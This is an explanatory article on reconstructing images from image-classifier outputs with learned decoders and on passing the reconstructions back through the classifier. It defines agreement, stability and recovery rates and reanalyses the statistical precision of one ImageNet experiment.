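# Passing reconstructed images back through a classifier: what agreement and disagreement with the original classification show

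## What is a learned inversion, and why pass its output back through the classifier?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "teapot". In a learned inversion, a second network, called the decoder, produces a picture from the numbers that the classifier computed about the original. Researchers train the decoder but leave the classifier unchanged. Their main aim is to find out what the classifier retains about its input. If a decoder can recover the colour of a car from a classifier's output, that output must depend on colour, or on something correlated with colour, even though the label "car" covers cars of every colour.

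The rebuilt picture, or reconstruction, is hard to judge by eye because it never matches the original exactly, and a person cannot tell which differences matter to the classifier. A common check is to send the reconstruction back through the classifier and see whether it gets the same class as the original.

### From image to class

ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Its layers transform these numbers in sequence, and the last block before the output stage produces a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 image positions with 2,048 values at each. Averaging over the positions leaves 2,048 pooled features. The network uses these to compute its logits, which are raw scores, one per class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most inversion experiments, has 1,000 classes, so there are 1,000 logits. Each logit is a weighted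 sum of the features plus a constant, a form described in the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, accordingly treat a deep network as a simple linear classifier acting on learned features.

Suppose a classifier with only four classes gives a photograph these logits: tabby cat 6.0, lynx 5.2, fox 2.0, teapot −1.5. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, here tabby cat. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives about 68%, 31%, 1% and nearly 0%. If the photograph shows a lynx, the prediction is wrong, but the logits still show that lynx came close.

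The margin is the difference between the highest logit and another class's logit, normally the second-highest. Here it is 0.8, so the top class is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as probable as the second. Adding 10 to all four logits would change neither the predicted class nor the probabilities, because both depend only on the differences between logits. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) and *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) both examine the margin as a confidence score for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer.

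An attacker can often overturn a standard classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A robust classifier is one trained to withstand this. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Robust training, as Engstrom and colleagues formulate it, looks for weights that keep the loss small even under the most damaging small alteration δ of each image:

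minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct class and ε the limit on the size of the alteration.

### Two ways back to an image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted classifiers by search. Write Φ(x) for the features or logits that the classifier computes from an image x, and x₀ for the original. Their method looks for the image x that minimises

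‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The expression before the plus sign is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the original's. R(x) is an image prior, a penalty on pictures that do not look like photographs (one version penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels), and λ sets the penalty's weight. The search starts from random noise, so its only information about the original comes from the features. The program then uses gradient descent to lower the total. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats this hundreds of times.

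Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search for each image with a decoder trained in advance. They passed ImageNet images through AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and trained the decoder to predict each image from its features, minimising squared pixel error. The trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with roughly 6 seconds for gradient search. The method also needs no gradients from the network under study, so it works on feature extractors that gradient search cannot handle.

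The decoder also learns an image prior from its training images, so nobody has to write one by hand. This makes a reconstruction harder to interpret, because it mixes what the features contain with what the decoder has learned about photographs in general. In one experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox extracted hand-designed features from greyscale copies of the images, so the features contained no colour information. The decoder still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly much of the time, though it occasionally got a colour wrong.

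Both approaches are still in use. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares its new method with Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and with a trained decoder. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) extended learned inversion to vision transformers, now common in computer vision, by training a small inverse for each stage of the network and chaining them together. Some image generators also use decoders of this kind. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on frozen image encoders and got reconstructions as good as or better than those of the autoencoder that such generators usually use. The output of these encoders is much easier to invert than a classifier's, because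 a typical encoder keeps 768 values for each of 256 image patches, which is as many numbers as a 256 by 256 colour picture contains.

### Many images, one set of features

A thousand logits contain far less information about the image. Training also pushes a classifier to give the same answer for a dog in any pose, light or setting, and so to discard those details. Many different images therefore end up with nearly the same features, which makes recovering the image an ill-posed problem, meaning that it has no unique answer. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five reconstructions from one set of AlexNet's 1,000 output values that differ visibly but are "practically equivalent" for the model.

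Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one photograph until a classifier's features for it nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. The result still looked like the starting photograph when they used a standard classifier, but resembled the unrelated one when they used a robust classifier. So two images can look very different even when a standard classifier computes nearly identical features for them.

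How a decoder handles this ambiguity depends on its training objective. Under squared pixel error, the best output for a given set of features is the average of all the images that could have produced them, weighted by how likely each one is. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the "expected pre-image". Suppose the features show that a picture contains one white dot on black, but the dot is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If white is 1 and black is 0, a decoder that outputs a white dot on one side has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so 1 on average. A decoder that outputs a grey dot of brightness 0.5 on each side always has an error of 0.5. The grey dots give a lower average error, even though the original could not have looked like that. Over a whole photograph, thousands of these averages produce blur.

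A generative decoder produces one possible image, so it has to make up any details the features don't determine. As in the toy case, drawing one image at random from the possible ones always gives twice the mean squared error of using their average. Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that perfectly natural-looking output never requires a larger error than that.

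A reconstruction can look natural and still show the wrong thing. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a decoder on three losses at once: the pixel error, the difference between features of the reconstruction and features of the original, and an adversarial loss, which is low when the decoder fools another network trained to tell reconstructions from real photographs. When they left out the feature loss, the images were sharp but showed objects that the originals did not contain, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blurred average satisfies the other two losses.

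Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, took this further with a decoder that receives only the logits and 120 random numbers, which allow variety in its output. Their adversarial network assesses whether a picture looks natural and whether it fits the logits. The reconstructions generally keep colour, texture and the broad background, but they lose left-right orientation, exact positions and often the number of objects. Logits from a robust classifier gave closer reconstructions than logits from a standard classifier of the same design. In a small test, four people picked the robust version in 76.5% of comparisons.

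### Recovering the image or recovering the features

Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 paper distinguishes two meanings of "inverse." In one, passing an image I through the classifier and then through the inverse gives back I.

Φ_L⁻¹(Φ(I)) ≈ I

Alternatively, a learned inversion can recover the features. It turns a set of features φ into a picture, and the classifier maps that picture back to φ.

Φ(Φ_R⁻¹(φ)) ≈ φ

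If two images have the same features, an inverse cannot recover both, because it returns only one image for those features. Recovering the features is a weaker requirement, since any image with the same features meets it. Search optimizes the feature match directly, without comparing pixels with the original, whereas a decoder trained on pixel error learns to reproduce the original image.

A perfect copy of an image would also have the same features, but an imperfect copy can match the original well in pixels and poorly in features, or the reverse. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured each reconstruction's distance from the original in both pixels and features, as a percentage of the average distance between two different test images. An error of 100% is no better than picking a test image at random. FC8 is AlexNet's last layer, with one value per class, and FC6 is two layers earlier.

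| Layer | Method | Image error | Feature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC8 | Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 84% | 9% |
| FC8 | Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, all three losses | 63% | 29% |
| FC6 | Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80% | 19% |
| FC6 | Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, all three losses | 55% | 48% |
| FC6 | Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, pixel error only | 46% | 79% |

At FC8, search produces pictures that match the original's features to within 9% but are almost as far from the original in pixels as a random photograph would be. The decoder's pictures are closer in pixels, but their features are about three times as far off. The contrast is greatest at FC6, where the decoder trained on pixel error alone has the lowest image error, but AlexNet's features for its output are not much closer to the right ones than a random photograph's would be. This is probably because the output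 is blurry and AlexNet was trained on sharp photographs.

Neither pixel distance nor feature distance alone shows whether a reconstruction is good. Pixel distance can be large even when a shift is harmless. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that a pattern of zebra stripes moved sideways by one stripe has twice the error of a plain grey picture. Feature distance doesn't distinguish changes that alter the predicted class from changes of the same size that don't. For the earlier photograph, with logits 6.0, 5.2, 2.0 and −1.5, a reconstruction with logits 5.5, 5.7, 2.0 and −1.5 is only 0.7 away in Euclidean distance but is classified as a lynx. Another with logits 8.0, 4.2, 0.0 and −1.5 is 3.0 away and is still classified as a tabby cat.

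Comparing the reconstruction's class with the original's avoids this problem. The original image goes through the classifier, a decoder reconstructs an image from the resulting features, and the reconstruction goes back through the classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used this method because they could not otherwise tell whether a feature error of 10% or 20% was small enough to ignore. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) use a modern image generator steered by a classifier's feature map as the decoder. They call the classifier's output the most reliable measure of reconstruction quality because some parts of the features matter more to the classifier than others. The agreement rate is the share of reconstructions that the classifier assigns to the same class as their originals.

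The predicted class can change after reconstruction even when the decoder works from logits, the largest of which identifies the original class. This is because the decoder has to turn the logits into an image, and the classifier receives only that image's pixels. Passing the image back through the classifier tests whether the reconstruction kept the information the classifier uses to predict the class.

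## How is the test run, and what does it count?

The test images should come from outside both networks' training sets, because a decoder may have partly memorised the images it was trained on. Each image then goes through five steps.

1. Run the original through the classifier. Record the predicted class and save the logits or features that the decoder needs.
2. Run the decoder on the saved values to get a reconstruction.
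3. Convert the reconstruction to the size and number format that the classifier expects.
4. Run the converted reconstruction through the same classifier.
5. Compare the new predicted class with the recorded one.

A mistake in step 3 can change the result, because decoders and classifiers often put pixel brightness on different scales. The decoder that Teterwak and colleagues built outputs values from −1 for black to 1 for white. The version of ResNet-18 in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) takes brightness from 0 to 1, with 0.485 subtracted from the red channel and the result divided by 0.229. If someone feeds it the decoder's raw output, white registers as a red brightness of 0.71 and black as 0.26. This in effect washes out the picture, and the agreement rate may drop for a reason unrelated to the decoder.

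Image size can also affect the result. The image generator that Neukirch and colleagues use produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, while their classifiers take inputs from 224 by 224 to 384 by 384, so they resize every reconstruction. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder produces only 64 by 64 pixels, and they used originals of that size too. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* shows that resizing an image in several steps instead of directly can change the class a classifier predicts. *SysNoise* (2023) tested more than 20 models with different image-loading libraries, up to 11 resizing methods and other small differences between software systems. Such mismatches lowered classification accuracy by up to 9.97%.

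A control run without the decoder can measure this effect by shrinking each original to the decoder's output size, enlarging it again and classifying it. If 10% of the originals change class, resizing could account for a similar share of the changes in the main test. Neukirch and colleagues instead controlled for the generator's own style. They generated images from class names alone, with no features from any photograph, and ResNet-50 gave the intended class for 68% of them.

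### The agreement rate

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier predicts for image x, and x̂ for the reconstruction of x. For N test images, the agreement rate is

A = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't. The name varies. Mahendran and Vedaldi call it classification consistency, Teterwak and colleagues iterative stability, and Neukirch and colleagues top-1 match. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) uses a formula of the same form for a different purpose, to compare the answers of two networks to one image.

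To see whether correctness matters, split the test images by the true class y. Let C be the set of originals that the classifier got right, so f(x) = y, and M the set that it got wrong. Then

A_C = (1/|C|) Σ_{i in C} 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

A_M = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

correct–incorrect gap = A_C − A_M

where |C| and |M| are the numbers of images in each set. The overall rate is an average of A_C and A_M, weighted by the size of the two sets, so it depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that two classifiers both have A_C = 60% and A_M = 30%. If one is right on 80% of the originals, its overall agreement rate is 54%. If the other is right on 60%, its rate is 48%, although reconstruction affects each group in exactly the same way. Comparisons between classifiers therefore need the separate rates.

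### Two meanings of "same class"

The reconstruction can be required to match either the original's predicted class or its true class, and the choice matters only when the original was misclassified, because otherwise the two are the same. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a lynx as a tabby cat. "The same class as the original" could then describe a reconstruction labelled as a tabby cat, which repeats the error, or one labelled as a lynx, which corrects it.

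The formula for A_M counts the tabby cat. This is stability: the share of misclassified originals whose reconstructions keep the wrong class. Recovery is the share whose reconstructions get the true class:

R_M = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = yᵢ]

Recovery is a kind of failure for a learned inversion, even though the classifier's answer improves. If a decoder's pictures reproduced the original features exactly, the classifier would repeat all its mistakes, giving 100% stability and 0% recovery.

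The choice can greatly change the size of the gap. Suppose a test uses 12 images, and the classifier gets 8 right and 4 wrong.

| Original | Keeps its predicted class | Changes to the true class | Changes to some other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified (8) | 5 (62.5%) | does not apply | 3 (37.5%) |
| Misclassified (4) | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) | 1 (25%) |

The misclassified group scores 25% on stability and 50% on recovery, so the gap is 62.5 − 25 = 37.5 points for stability and 62.5 − 50 = 12.5 points for recovery. If the fourth misclassified image had also returned to its true class, recovery would be 75% and the recovery gap would be −12.5 points, while stability would stay the same.

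Accuracy on the reconstructions can't replace these counts. Six of the 12 images changed class when reconstructed, but the number classified correctly fell only from 8 to 7, partly because two of the changes corrected errors.

Papers don't always define their measure clearly. Teterwak and colleagues report how often a reconstruction is "classified identically as the ground truth". This is almost certainly stability. Although "ground truth" usually means the correct label in machine learning, they also write about cases where "the ground truth was incorrectly classified", and only an image can be incorrectly classified. Mahendran and Vedaldi, and Neukirch and colleagues, also compare with the classifier's own answer for the original. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) trains a decoder purely to make a fixed classifier output the true label, with no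 term for resemblance to the original. A high recovery rate from such a decoder would partly reflect its training objective.

The best practice is to report all three outcomes for misclassified originals: the same wrong class, the true class, and a third class. Stability alone gives only an upper limit on recovery. For instance, Teterwak and colleagues found 35% stability for a robust classifier, so recovery could be anywhere from 0 to 65%. Raw counts also help, because a fairly accurate classifier leaves few misclassified images to test. In the example, a single image changes either rate by 25 percentage points.

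### Variants of the comparison

Comparing only the top classes does not distinguish a near miss from a complete change of subject. A top-5 match can help by checking whether the original's predicted class is among the reconstruction's five highest-scoring classes. For ResNet-50, Neukirch and colleagues report a top-5 match of 87% and a top-1 match of 63%. A large difference between the two means that in many reconstructions the original class falls from first place but stays in the top five. If the original was misclassified, however, the top five may include both the wrong class and the true one. That reconstruction would count towards both stability and recovery, and the three outcomes would no longer add up to 100%.

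Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from brain scans often use a more lenient test. As described in *Contrast, Attend and Diffuse to Decode High-Resolution Images from Brain Activities* (2023), an image classifier first labels the original photograph. The program then draws n − 1 other classes at random and counts a success if the reconstruction scores higher for the original's label than for any of them. It repeats this over many trials. *Seeing through the Brain* (2023) uses n = 50. Neither test needs human labels, but this test's scores are not comparable with an ordinary agreement rate, because a random draw usually misses the closest competing classes. If only one of the other 999 ImageNet classes outscores the original's label, the reconstruction fails the ordinary test. But 49 random classes include that class only about 5% of the time, so the reconstruction passes about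 95% of the trials. If ten classes outscore the original's label, it still passes about 60%.

Other measures ignore the predicted class and compare features. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the squared distance between the two sets of features by the squared length of the original's:

‖Φ(x̂) − Φ(x)‖² / ‖Φ(x)‖²

Neukirch and colleagues instead use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. They calculate it at each position of the feature map and take the median. Such measures can detect drift in reconstructions that keep their class, but it is hard to know what counts as a large value. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, avoided this problem by using ranks. They ranked the original against other ImageNet validation images by closeness to its reconstruction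 in feature space, so a rank of 1 means that no other image was closer. The average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for the networks trained without labels, and 5.65 for an ordinary classifier.

It is also possible to compare the full set of output probabilities. If p holds the probabilities for the original and q those for the reconstruction, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

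The KL divergence between two probability distributions, p and q, is zero when they are identical. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, so swapping p and q doesn't change its value.

These divergences show changes in confidence that the top class hides. Of the two earlier reconstructions of the lynx photograph, the one still classified as a tabby cat raises that class from 68% to 98% and has a KL divergence of 0.61, while the one that changes to lynx has a divergence of only 0.12. The same thing happens on real data. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model to imitate another, the teacher. The version that matched the teacher's top choice more often (94.25% against 93.82%) was also further from the teacher's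 probabilities, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0172 against 0.0147. A divergence is therefore worth reporting alongside the agreement rate, but can't replace it.

A decoder with a random input can produce several reconstructions from the same features. With only one reconstruction per image, an agreement rate of 60% could mean that 60% of the images always keep their class, or that every image keeps it 60% of the time. Repeated samples can distinguish these cases. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) takes five samples for each set of features and averages every score over them. If every image had a 60% chance of keeping its class on each independent draw, averaging would give 60% agreement, a majority vote over five draws would give 68%, and counting an image as stable when any of the five matched would give 99%. Extra samples don't make up for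 a shortage of images, because five reconstructions of each of 4 misclassified photographs still describe only 4 photographs.

Finally, a second classifier can assess the reconstructions. If only the classifier under study gives a reconstruction its original class, the reconstruction may depend on quirks of that network. A second classifier is also an easy substitute for human viewers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* studied artificial images and sounds made to produce the same internal response in a network as a natural image or sound. How well people recognised them was "well predicted" by how well other networks did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) likewise describes other models and people as equally suitable judges of such images.

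A test that uses a second classifier needs to state which original answer the reconstruction's label is compared with. Perera and colleagues compare outside models' answers for the reconstruction with the same models' answers for the original. If the second classifier recognises a lynx that the first missed in the original photograph, and also calls the reconstruction a lynx, the result is stable when compared with its own original answer but a recovery when compared with the first classifier's.

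Swapping classifiers can also show whether agreement depends on anything particular to the network under study. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* points out that two networks may agree simply because both are accurate, and checks for this by including a student trained from an unrelated teacher. The equivalent here is to give a classifier reconstructions made from another network's features. When Neukirch and colleagues did this, ResNet-50's top-1 match was 72% for pictures made from the features of ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier, and 63% for pictures made from its own. A high agreement rate may therefore result more from a clear picture of the object than from a faithful copy of what the classifier computed.

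## What did the ImageNet experiment find?

Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructed images back through two ImageNet classifiers and split the results by whether the original image had been classified correctly. With a robust classifier, 54% of reconstructions kept their class when the original classification was correct, and 35% when it was wrong. With a standard classifier, the rates were 49.3% and 29.9%. These figures come from a short passage in the supplement, since the paper is mainly about how much visual detail survives in the logits.

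### How the decoder works

The decoder is a modified version of BigGAN, an image generator that normally takes a class label as input. The label is a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the wanted class and 0 for all the others. Teterwak and colleagues replaced the label with the classifier's 1,000 logits, which contain much more information. For the lynx photograph in the earlier four-class example, the label "tabby cat" would be (1, 0, 0, 0), while the logits (6.0, 5.2, 2.0, −1.5) also show that lynx scored almost as high.

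The decoder starts from 120 random numbers. It turns them into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 1,536 values, or channels, at each position, then doubles the grid's width and height four times to reach 64 by 64 pixels. The logits come in along the way, through batch normalisation. This is a standard operation that shifts and rescales each channel to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of images. The decoder then rescales the channel again, using two numbers that small networks compute from the logits z:

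y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean(y)) / sd(y) + β(z)

Here y is a value in the channel before the operation and y′ is the value after it. If one channel controls stripes, logits that favour tabby cat could produce a large γ, which strengthens the stripes, while logits that favour teapot could produce a γ near zero, which removes them. Every channel in every such layer has its own γ and β, so the logits can affect both the coarse layout and the fine texture.

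The second network, the discriminator, sees either a real photograph or a reconstruction, along with the logits, and gives it a score:

D(x̄, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x̄)

Ψ(x̄) is a list of 1,536 features that the discriminator computes from the image x̄. The vector w₁ holds one learned weight per feature, and the learned matrix W₂ converts the logits into a second set of weights. Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms:

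D(x̄, z) = w₁ᵀΨ(x̄) + (W₂z)ᵀΨ(x̄)

The first term depends only on the image, and training makes it high for pictures that look real. The second is high when the picture has the features that the logits weight positively. As a simplified example, suppose a discriminator has just two features, "whiskers" and "spout", and a picture scores 2 and 0 on them. If the logits for a cat give the weights 1.5 and −1, the second term is 3. If the logits for a teapot give −1 and 1.5, it is −2. The first term is the same in both cases, so the picture gets a higher total score with the cat logits because it matches them better.

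In training, the discriminator minimises the average of

max(−1, D(x̂, z)) − min(1, D(x, z))

where x is the original and x̂ the reconstruction. This pushes the scores of reconstructions down to −1 and those of real photographs up to 1, with no reward for going further. The decoder minimises −D(x̂, z), so it tries to raise the score of its own pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder needed three losses and a choice of how to weight them, whereas this one needs only the discriminator's score.

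Training with this objective doesn't involve passing reconstructions back through the classifier. The discriminator learns from examples which images go with which logits, and the decoder learns from the discriminator. Reclassifying the reconstructions is therefore a fairer test than it would be if the decoder had been trained to preserve the class. However, a change of class may occur because the discriminator has only imperfectly learned how the classifier maps images to logits.

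Teterwak and colleagues trained the decoders on the same ImageNet images as the classifiers, for 250,000 steps with 2,048 images per step. They tested the decoders on images that neither the decoders nor the classifiers had trained on. Each classifier had its own decoder, so comparing the robust and standard classifiers means comparing two classifier-decoder pairs.

### The two classifiers

Both classifiers are versions of ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The robust one comes from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary robust training is slow because it searches for a damaging alteration of each image at every step. A faster, weaker search can produce a classifier whose loss is so jagged around each image that simple attacks fail, although harmful alterations still exist. Qin and colleagues added a penalty that grows when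 the loss near a training image departs from a straight-line prediction. This smooths the loss, so a short search is enough, and training on ImageNet ran five times faster. Their best classifier was right on 47% of test images under a strong attack that could change every pixel by up to 4 units on a scale of 0 to 255.

Qin and colleagues call a classifier robust at an image if its top class stays the same under every alteration within the limit of 4 units per pixel. The agreement rate measures how often the top class stays the same after reconstruction, but a reconstruction differs from its original by far more than that limit. A classifier that is robust in their sense may therefore still assign the reconstruction a different class.

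Teterwak and colleagues also trained a decoder for Inception-V3, another widely used classifier of the time, but give no agreement rates for it. All three classifiers date from 2016 to 2019, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes. The ConvNeXt model that Perera and colleagues inverted in 2026 is 86.4% accurate.

### The agreement rates

The test used "500 samples from 50 classes". The 500 is almost certainly the total, or about ten images per class, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class (*A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, 2017).

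| Classifier | Correctly classified originals | Misclassified originals | Correct–incorrect gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% | 19.0 points |
| Standard ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 19.4 points |

Picking among the 1,000 classes at random would give 0.1% agreement, so even the lowest observed rate is about 300 times chance. But even when the classifier was right about the original image, it assigned roughly half of the reconstructions to a different class. Agreement was about 1.5 times as likely after a correct classification as after a wrong one with the robust classifier, and about 1.6 times as likely with the standard classifier.

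The rates for misclassified originals almost certainly measure stability (how often the reconstruction keeps the wrong class), not recovery (how often it gets the true one). The passage's title, "Iterative Stability", supports this reading. If it is right, the robust classifier gave the same wrong class to the reconstructions of 35% of the misclassified images.

The gap depends on this reading. If 35% were instead the share of misclassified images that the classifier corrected on the second pass, it could have repeated its mistake on up to 65% of them. That is higher than the 54% of correctly classified images that kept their label, so wrong classifications might have been more stable than correct ones.

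### How the reconstructions looked

Teterwak and colleagues had reason to expect a visible difference between the groups. If a classifier mistakes a lynx for a tabby cat because it has picked up the features of a tabby cat, a decoder working from its logits might draw a tabby cat. Decoders for handwritten characters have reproduced this kind of mistake. In an example from *Style Memory* (2018), a network took a 3 for a 5 with 71% confidence, and the reconstruction looked more like a 5. When the researchers replaced the network's class output with the correct label, the reconstruction looked more like a 3. In an example from *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), a classifier took a 9 for a 7, and the reconstruction from the top layer was also a 7.

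In the ImageNet experiment, reconstructions of misclassified photographs looked as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that the classifier's internal description of the image is sound and that its errors come from badly placed boundaries between classes. They call the difference in agreement rates "substantial" given how similar the reconstructions look.

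The experiment also included images altered to make both classifiers fail. With the robust classifier, the reconstructions of these images looked about as good as those of ordinary misclassified images. With the standard classifier, some reconstructions differed a lot from the originals. For example, a fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. The paper gives no agreement rates for these images.

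The claim that the two groups look alike is based on inspecting examples. The paper's two measurements of visual quality compare classifiers or decoders, without separating correct from incorrect classifications. In one, four people preferred the robust classifier's reconstructions to the standard classifier's in 76.5% of comparisons. Each comparison used 64 images. The same people preferred the new decoder to Dosovitskiy and Brox's 87.5% of the time, and were almost evenly divided between the standard ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, with 52.7% for ResNet.

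The other measurement is LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the features that a trained network computes from them. A lower value means a closer match.

| Classifier | Decoder | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | Teterwak and colleagues | 0.314 |
| Robust ResNet-152 | Dosovitskiy and Brox | 0.309 |
| Standard ResNet-152 | Teterwak and colleagues | 0.376 |
| Inception-V3 | Teterwak and colleagues | 0.388 |

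Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder scores slightly better on LPIPS, although the human judges overwhelmingly rejected it. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's training, which minimises a loss very similar to LPIPS. The robust classifier gives closer reconstructions than the standard one according to both LPIPS and the human judges.

Closeness to the original doesn't seem to explain the gap between correctly and incorrectly classified images. The robust classifier's reconstructions are closer overall, but those of its misclassified images kept their class only 35% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the standard classifier's correctly classified images. Separate LPIPS scores for the two groups would help, since someone looking through a page of examples could easily miss a modest difference in quality.

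### How precise are the figures?

The paper gives percentages without group sizes or error bars. The calculations below, which are not from the paper, assume that each classifier classified 350 originals correctly and 150 incorrectly, an accuracy of 70%.

That figure is plausible. A robust ResNet-101 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) classified 71.0% of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly, and a standard ResNet-50 in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) reached 77.0%. The true figure could be lower, because both classifiers worked at normal resolution, while Teterwak and colleagues used originals of only 64 by 64 pixels. In the 2019 paper, testing the same ResNet-50 on larger images raised its accuracy to 78.4%.

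For two independent groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For the robust classifier, the standard error of the 19-point gap is √(0.54 × 0.46/350 + 0.35 × 0.65/150), or about 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from roughly 10 to 28 points. The interval for the standard classifier is almost the same.

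The assumed split between correctly classified and misclassified images matters little. With 250 images in each group, the interval would still be about 10 to 28, and with 450 correct and 50 misclassified, it would be 5 to 33. It would include zero only if the classifier had misclassified about 25 images or fewer, an accuracy of at least 95%.

The standard classifier's figures rule that out, if the 500 images are the total and each counts once. Both 29.9% and 49.3% must come from whole numbers of images. The assumed split of 350 and 150 can't be exactly right, because 45 out of 150 is 30.0% and 44 is 29.3%. A split of 353 correctly classified and 147 misclassified images does fit, with 174 and 44 keeping their class. Several other splits also fit, but none has fewer than 117 misclassified images. Even at 117, the interval for the standard classifier's gap is about 10 to 29 points.

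Ten images of the same class are not fully independent. If the decoder reconstructs violins badly, the violins will tend to change class together. If this doubled the variance, the robust classifier's interval would widen to about 6 to 32, which is still above zero. So the gap is very probably real for these classifiers, decoders and classes, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

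The evidence for the robust classifier's lead over the standard one is much weaker. Teterwak and colleagues took the lead as a sign that the decoder better preserves the features the robust classifier uses. Among correctly classified originals, the lead is 4.7 points with a standard error of about 3.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 12. Among misclassified originals, it is 5.1 points with a standard error of about 5.4. Combining the two groups gives a lead of 4.8 points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 11, which is compatible with no difference.

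The experiment was too small to settle this. If the true lead were 4.7 points, a test with 350 correct images per classifier would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The usual target is 80%. The number of images needed per classifier is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.54 × 0.46 + 0.493 × 0.507] / 0.047²

which comes to about 1,770 correctly classified images, or five times as many as assumed here.

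This treats the two sets of images as unrelated. Both classifiers probably saw the same 500 originals, so a paired analysis, which compares the two outcomes for each image, could be more precise. Even then, a lead of 4.7 points with 350 images would be significant only if the correlation between the two outcomes were about 0.6 or more. The paper doesn't give the image-by-image results needed to check this.

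The two gaps, 19.0 and 19.4 points, are close, but this is weak evidence that robust training leaves the gap unchanged. The difference between them has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the true gaps could differ by 12 or 13 points in either direction, and much of their similarity may be due to chance.

### Has anyone repeated the split?

A literature search up to December 2026 found no later study that reports agreement separately for correct and incorrect classifications. Later work on inversion gives a single agreement rate for all images, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did earlier, or uses a different measure.

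The method in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design because it also reconstructs ImageNet images from all 1,000 logits. The paper used a separate classifier to evaluate the reconstructions and reports 49% overlap with the target's top five classes. Perera and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, to classify reconstructions from five networks. CLIP assigned 79% to 81% of the reconstructions to the same class as their originals. Rathjens and colleagues report accuracy on the reconstructions, for example 60% for a vision transformer. That accuracy includes both images classified correctly both times and images classified correctly only after reconstruction.

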